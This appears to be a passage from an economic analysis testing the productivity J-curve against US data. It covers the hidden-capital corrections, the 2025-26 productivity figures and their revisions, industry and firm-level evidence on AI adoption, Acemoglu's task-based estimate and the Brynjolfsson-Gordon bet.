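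If these estimates are roughly right, American firms have built trillions of dollars of capital that the national accounts leave out. But the timing does not fit the original Solow paradox, which the 2018 draft uses as an example of the J-curve. The draft's corrected and official series begin to differ noticeably only in the 1990s, after Solow made his remark. The stock of computers in 1987 was too small to raise growth much, and the unmeasured investment that went with it was therefore too small to distort the statistics much.

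In the late 1990s, firms were increasing their unmeasured investment so quickly that true TFP growth was higher than the official figures. On these estimates, the extra growth of that boom was not mainly a delayed return on training and software from earlier years.

The J-curve also fails to explain the slowdown after 2004, which is easy to miss because its authors had set out to explain slow growth in an age of rapid innovation. These are the draft's figures, in percentage points a year:

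| | 1995–2004 | 2005–2017 | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured TFP growth | 1.63 | 0.40 | 1.23 |
| Corrected TFP growth | 2.53 | 0.85 | 1.68 |
| Size of the correction | 0.90 | 0.45 | |

The correction raises growth both before and after 2004, but by twice as much before, so the slowdown gets bigger. The correction after 2004 would have to be 2.13 percentage points a year, nearly five times the estimate, to eliminate the slowdown. The published levels also suggest that most of the growth missing from the official figures occurred before 2004. Corrected TFP was 11.3% above official TFP by 2004, and rose only about another 4% relative to it over the next 13 years.

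Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this result and note that it depends on a constant multiplier. They add that the slowdown would shrink if each dollar of software now needs more training and reorganisation than it did in the 1990s. That is possible, but they had no yearly estimates for software to check this, and the multiplier would have to rise enormously to close the gap.

### Doubts about the method

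A high share price can reflect weak competition rather than hidden capital. If customers cannot easily leave a software company, it can charge high prices, and investors will pay for the future profits. Nobody gave up any output to create those profits, so the correction would add investment that never took place. This is a serious problem for an estimate that relies heavily on computers, since some of the most valuable technology companies face little competition.

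Investors can also be too optimistic. In the draft's year-by-year regressions, the market value of a dollar of R&D varied a great deal, rising and falling with share prices in general. Employees keep their training when share prices crash, so at least part of that variation must come from changes in investors' mood or in interest rates.

Even if share prices are right, the regressions show only that companies with more computers are worth more, and those companies may also be better managed. The multiplier is an average for everything a company has installed, but the formula applies it to new spending. A retailer's first online ordering system may force it to retrain its staff and customers, but the fifth upgrade probably does not. A constant multiplier would therefore be too high for recent years, while explaining the slowdown with the J-curve would require the opposite.

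Some of the supposedly hidden capital is already in the national accounts. US statisticians have counted software as investment since 1999 and R&D since 2013. Part of the $11.80 that investors paid for each dollar of computer capital was probably for software, including programs that companies wrote for themselves. Applying the full multiplier to both hardware and software therefore risks counting some assets twice.

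Intangible investment can also be measured by what firms spend on it, without using stock market values. *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (2009), by Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel, adds up firms' spending on software, R&D, design, brands, training and organisation, and treats the part likely to bring benefits for more than a year as investment. For organisation, it includes a fifth of managers' pay, assuming that managers spend about a fifth of their time on it. The paper estimates that US statistics in 2003 left out as much as $800 billion of investment a year and more than $3 trillion of capital.

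Monopoly profits and share-price bubbles do not affect these figures, but the method depends on guesses about managers' time and about how fast skills and brands wear out. It also values a reorganisation at what it cost, whether or not it succeeded, and misses costs that firms never record, such as the output they lose while staff learn a new system. A low cost-based estimate therefore does not prove that the market-based one is too high.

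The two methods differ on TFP as well as on the size of the hidden stock. Corrado, Hulten and Sichel found that counting intangibles makes labour productivity grow faster, but that capital deepening then accounts for more of the growth and TFP for less. The J-curve correction raises TFP growth over much the same years. Whether the official figures made American firms look more or less innovative than they were therefore depends on how the missing intangibles are measured.

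### AI in 2017

The 2018 draft also includes a rough calculation for AI. US GDP grew 2.72% a year in 2000–07 and 2.17% in 2010–17. The 0.55-point difference was worth $107 billion in 2017, when GDP was $19.5 trillion. Companies' measured investment in AI in 2016 was $26 billion to $39 billion. Unmeasured AI investment would account for the missing $107 billion if firms had made $2.70 to $4.10 of it for every measured dollar. That is a multiplier of 3.7 to 5.1, well below the 11.8 for computers, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered it plausible.

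The calculation covers only one year. Measured AI investment had grown by 300% since 2013, and they accepted that AI probably explained little of the slow growth before 2017. The requirement is also harder to meet than the ratio suggests, because GDP growth depends on the increase in hidden investment, not its level. A rise from nothing to $107 billion would lower measured growth by 0.55 points once, but not again if hidden investment then stayed at $107 billion. To hold growth down by that much for seven years, hidden investment would have had to rise by about $100 billion every year and reach some $700 billion, or around 20 times the measured spending on AI.

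## Whether AI shows in the productivity figures of 2025 and 2026

US productivity growth has picked up since the J-curve model appeared. Syverson puts growth in output per hour at about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, after the large swings of the pandemic. The latest official figure is 2.1% for the year to the third quarter of 2026, from *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). AI use spread during the same period, reaching nearly 40% of American adults under 65 by late 2024, according to *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026). Productivity growth is no longer weak, but economists disagree about whether AI has contributed to the improvement.

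### The record since 2019

The new pace of productivity growth is fast only compared with the 2010s. BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in September, puts average growth at 2.1% a year from the end of 2019 to mid-2026, the same as the average since 1947 and well below the rate during the 1995–2004 boom. Still, an extra 0.7 points a year would make GDP per person about 7% higher after a decade.

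Quarterly figures are too erratic to show a trend. At annual rates, productivity fell 0.9% in the first quarter of 2025 and rose 5.2% in the third. It grew 0.8% and 1.4% in the first two quarters of 2026, then 3.6% in the third, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). BLS also revises its estimates. It initially put first-quarter 2026 growth at 0.8% and cut it to 0.3% in June, as Quartz (2026) reported, but had returned it to 0.8% by September.

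Total factor productivity (TFP) has grown more slowly than output per hour. The St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* shows TFP growth of 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. Since output per hour grew a little over 2% in 2025, more than half of that growth came from capital deepening and changes in the workforce.

The San Francisco Fed also publishes TFP adjusted for utilization, which removes gains that come from running existing workers and machines harder. This measure grew only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, according to *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Luck contrasts this with labour productivity growth of about 2.5% and concludes that almost nothing remains once the effect of harder use is removed.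 That overstates the effect of utilization, because TFP also excludes gains from capital deepening. If AI raised output per hour mainly by giving workers more computing power, utilization-adjusted TFP would exclude most of the gain. But the figure does not support the idea that American firms are getting much more out of the same inputs.

### The "harvest phase"

In February 2026 Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the gains from AI had become visible. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) explains his reasoning. Official statisticians had just cut their estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy seemed to be growing quickly, so each worker must have produced more. Brynjolfsson estimated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double its average over the previous decade, and wrote that the US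 was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase".

In March, BLS (2026) reported that productivity grew 2.2% from 2024 to 2025, comparing annual averages, and 2.8% from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. By September, BLS had revised both figures down.

| Labour productivity growth | 2024, as of September 2026 | 2025, first estimate | 2025, as of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
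| Annual average | 3.0% | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| Fourth quarter to fourth quarter | 2.3% | 2.8% | 2.5% |

Brynjolfsson's 2.7% was therefore a good forecast of the initial fourth-quarter figure but is slightly too high for the revised one. It is not close to the annual average, and by that measure productivity grew more slowly in 2025 than in 2024. Neither measure shows a sharp break in 2025. Brynjolfsson had cautioned that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm a trend, and growth was weak in the first half of 2026.

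The claim also fits awkwardly with the J-curve. In the model, the harvest comes only after investment growth has slowed, but spending on AI was still rising rapidly in 2026. If the model is right, generative AI, which produces text, images and code, was probably still in its investment phase. Rock's view that the gains now visible come from the machine learning of the 2010s avoids this problem, but it also means that the figures contain little information about generative AI, the kind most people are now arguing about.

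### Timing and industries

Syverson thinks the timing makes it unlikely that AI alone started the acceleration. It began in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released and when AI investment was still small compared with the economy. Americans had been changing jobs and starting businesses at unusually high rates since the pandemic, and both can raise productivity by moving workers to better firms. Federal Reserve Board staff reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate generative AI, though they think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects.

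AI could have contributed later to an acceleration that something else started. One check is whether the industries that use AI most have improved most. Syverson compared the change in each sector's contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25 with the employment-weighted share of its companies using AI in 2025. Sectors that used more AI tended to improve more, but the correlation was too weak to rule out chance. Retail was the main exception, with low AI use and a large improvement. There are so few sectors that excluding retail more than doubles the correlation, although Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient observation is risky.

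In the Kansas City Fed bulletin *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) also found faster productivity growth in industries with more AI. But a small set of industries accounted for most of the national pickup, and AI adoption explained little of it.

Industries that use AI heavily may have had faster productivity growth all along. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sort industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes information, finance and professional services, but the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady. If AI were having an effect, the gap in growth between the groups should widen, and so far there is no clear sign of that.

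*Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) is more positive. Highfill and Samuels work at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the national accounts. The accounts have no separate line for AI, so the two researchers estimated its effect indirectly from industry data. In their baseline model, AI raises productivity and reduces the use of inputs, though they qualify this result with an alternative model.

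The CSIS analysis offers a rival explanation. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. When they later let staff go or stopped hiring, output per hour rose without any new technology. Luck found that growth in hours slowed most after 2022 in the industries that had kept the most surplus labour. None of six measures of AI exposure, including one based on about two million conversations with the chatbot Claude, predicted that slowdown or the industries' productivity gains.

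He also contrasts the period with the late 1990s, when output was growing at about 5% a year. Since 2022 output has grown at roughly its earlier pace while growth in hours has almost stopped. That pattern fits the release of surplus workers, but labour-saving software would also produce it. The argument therefore depends on the industry results, which stop in 2024, before most of the boom in AI investment. Firms also eventually run out of surplus workers, so if productivity keeps growing at more than 2% a year, it will become harder to attribute this to staffing decisions made in 2021.

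Whether AI is raising productivity matters for the federal budget. The Congressional Budget Office lowered its productivity forecast in 2017, and in February 2026 it included a gain from AI in its projections for the first time. Luck estimates that if the recent acceleration in productivity proves temporary, the government could have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more over ten years than forecasters now expect.

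### What data centres do to the statistics

Data centre construction is the most visible part of the AI boom, and statisticians measure most of it. Suppose a company builds a $1 billion data centre, spending $700 million on imported servers and $300 million on American construction. Investment rises by $1 billion, but statisticians subtract imports when calculating GDP, so GDP rises by only $300 million. Soto and colleagues estimate that AI-related investment contributed meaningfully to US growth from 2025 to early 2026, but computer imports offset much of that contribution in quarters when they rose sharply.

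Once a data centre opens, its whole cost counts as capital, so measured total factor productivity falls if the servers stand idle. If customers use them, output per hour can rise through capital deepening, as it did with computers in the late 1990s, whether or not the customers become more efficient.

The J-curve concerns hidden investment by the companies that use a technology, such as an insurer retraining its claims staff to work with AI. In the model, this investment rises in proportion to measured spending on software and hardware. AI has weakened this link, because cloud companies own the servers and their customers rent them. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives at US firms, found little capital deepening among companies using AI, most of which rent intangible capital from providers. Multiplying the cost of a data centre by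 ten, as the 2018 draft did for ordinary computers, would therefore attribute a huge hidden investment to the data centre, while the insurer's retraining might come with almost no measured investment from which to estimate it.

The J-curve could be hiding some of AI's gains, but it is unlikely to be hiding a very large effect for long. To lower measured productivity growth by one percentage point in a year, unmeasured investment must rise by 1% of output. Workers' pay is about 53% of output in the BLS figures, so if the investment consists only of working time, it would take 1.9% of all hours, or about 45 minutes of a 40-hour week for every worker in American business. Firms might manage this for a year, but to hide another point of growth the next year, they would have to add 45 minutes more.

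### Evidence from firms

Experiments on particular tasks have found much larger gains than those in the national figures. In Brynjolfsson's research on customer-service agents, a language model raised productivity by as much as 34%, according to Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025). But faster work on one task may do little for a company if the delay lies elsewhere. A Silicon Valley law firm described in the same report built an AI tool to review standard contracts for cloud services, but lawyers still had to check each contract. The firm's chief innovation officer compared the tool to a new employee who slows everyone down at first.

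*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), by Kristina McElheran, Brynjolfsson and two co-authors, provides the closest evidence for a J-curve within firms. It uses US Census surveys of tens of thousands of manufacturers in 2017 and 2021, before generative AI. Productivity fell by 1.33 percentage points in the short run at firms that adopted AI. Better firms are more likely to adopt AI, which hides some of the loss. An attempt to correct for this raises the estimated loss to as much as 60 points, which is too large to be believable for a typical factory. Over a longer period, adopters tended to outperform similar non-adopters.

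A dip followed by a recovery fits the productivity J-curve, but at least part of the dip was a real loss of efficiency rather than hidden investment. Older firms also cut back on structured management, such as monitoring performance against targets. This accounted for nearly a third of their losses and did not build an asset.

*Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Ivan Yotzov and co-authors, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or nearly half a percentage point a year.

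One would expect this whether AI's gains were delayed or small. The forecasts do not help much, since people who have just bought a technology usually expect it to help them. The survey by Baslandze and colleagues is ambiguous in the same way. Executives perceived larger gains from AI than were measured. The difference may appear later as higher sales, especially since most of the gains seemed to come from innovation and demand instead of cost cutting. Or the executives may be overestimating what AI does for them. Researchers would have to follow the same firms for several more years to find out.

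### How large the effect could be

Daron Acemoglu, who had earlier questioned how much computers did for manufacturers, expects little from AI in the next decade. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he uses a standard result in growth accounting:

TFP gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI improves × average cost saving on those tasks

He assumes that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to use in 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggest that AI cuts labour costs on such tasks by about 27%. Labour is about half of total cost, so the overall saving is about 14%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a TFP gain of less than 0.7% over the decade, or under 0.1 percentage points a year.

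In *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different values into Acemoglu's formula. They used studies that found more tasks exposed to AI, a larger share of those tasks profitable to automate, and larger savings. Their estimates ranged from under 0.1 to more than 1.2 percentage points a year, with a median of about 0.7, roughly ten times Acemoglu's estimate. The formula multiplies these three inputs, so doubling each of them makes the result eight times as large.

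The formula leaves out new products and any speedup in research, which could make both estimates too low. It also leaves out the cost of reorganising, which could make them too high in the early years.

The higher estimate happens to be about the size of the whole acceleration in US labour productivity since 2022. An effect as small as Acemoglu estimates would be impossible to detect, because BLS routinely revises its figures by more than that. The national data therefore cannot confirm his estimate, but several years of growth well above 2%, concentrated in industries that use AI heavily, would suggest that it is too low.

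### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have bet $400 on US productivity growth through the website Long Bets. Brynjolfsson wins if growth in private non-farm business averages more than 1.8% a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. When they made the bet, the average for the 2010s was 1.1%, according to *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Gordon expects AI to help, but less than electricity or computers did. He told Marketplace that smartphones and apps were minor compared with the change from horses to trucks.

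Brynjolfsson is ahead in his bet on productivity growth, which he wins if it averages more than 1.8% a year for ten years. BLS reports growth in output per hour of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, a total of about 14% by mid-2026. He needs about 20% over the ten years, so growth of about 1.2% a year from mid-2026 would be enough, which is less than in the 2010s by the current figures. Fourteen forecasters on Metaculus collectively give him a 66% chance of winning. That looks low, although a slump or large revisions could still erase his lead.

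The bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon is a poor test of AI because it covers all productivity growth since 2020, including any that came from the pandemic, new businesses and firms letting surplus workers go. Brynjolfsson could win even if AI contributed almost nothing, or if Gordon is right that AI matters less than electricity did.
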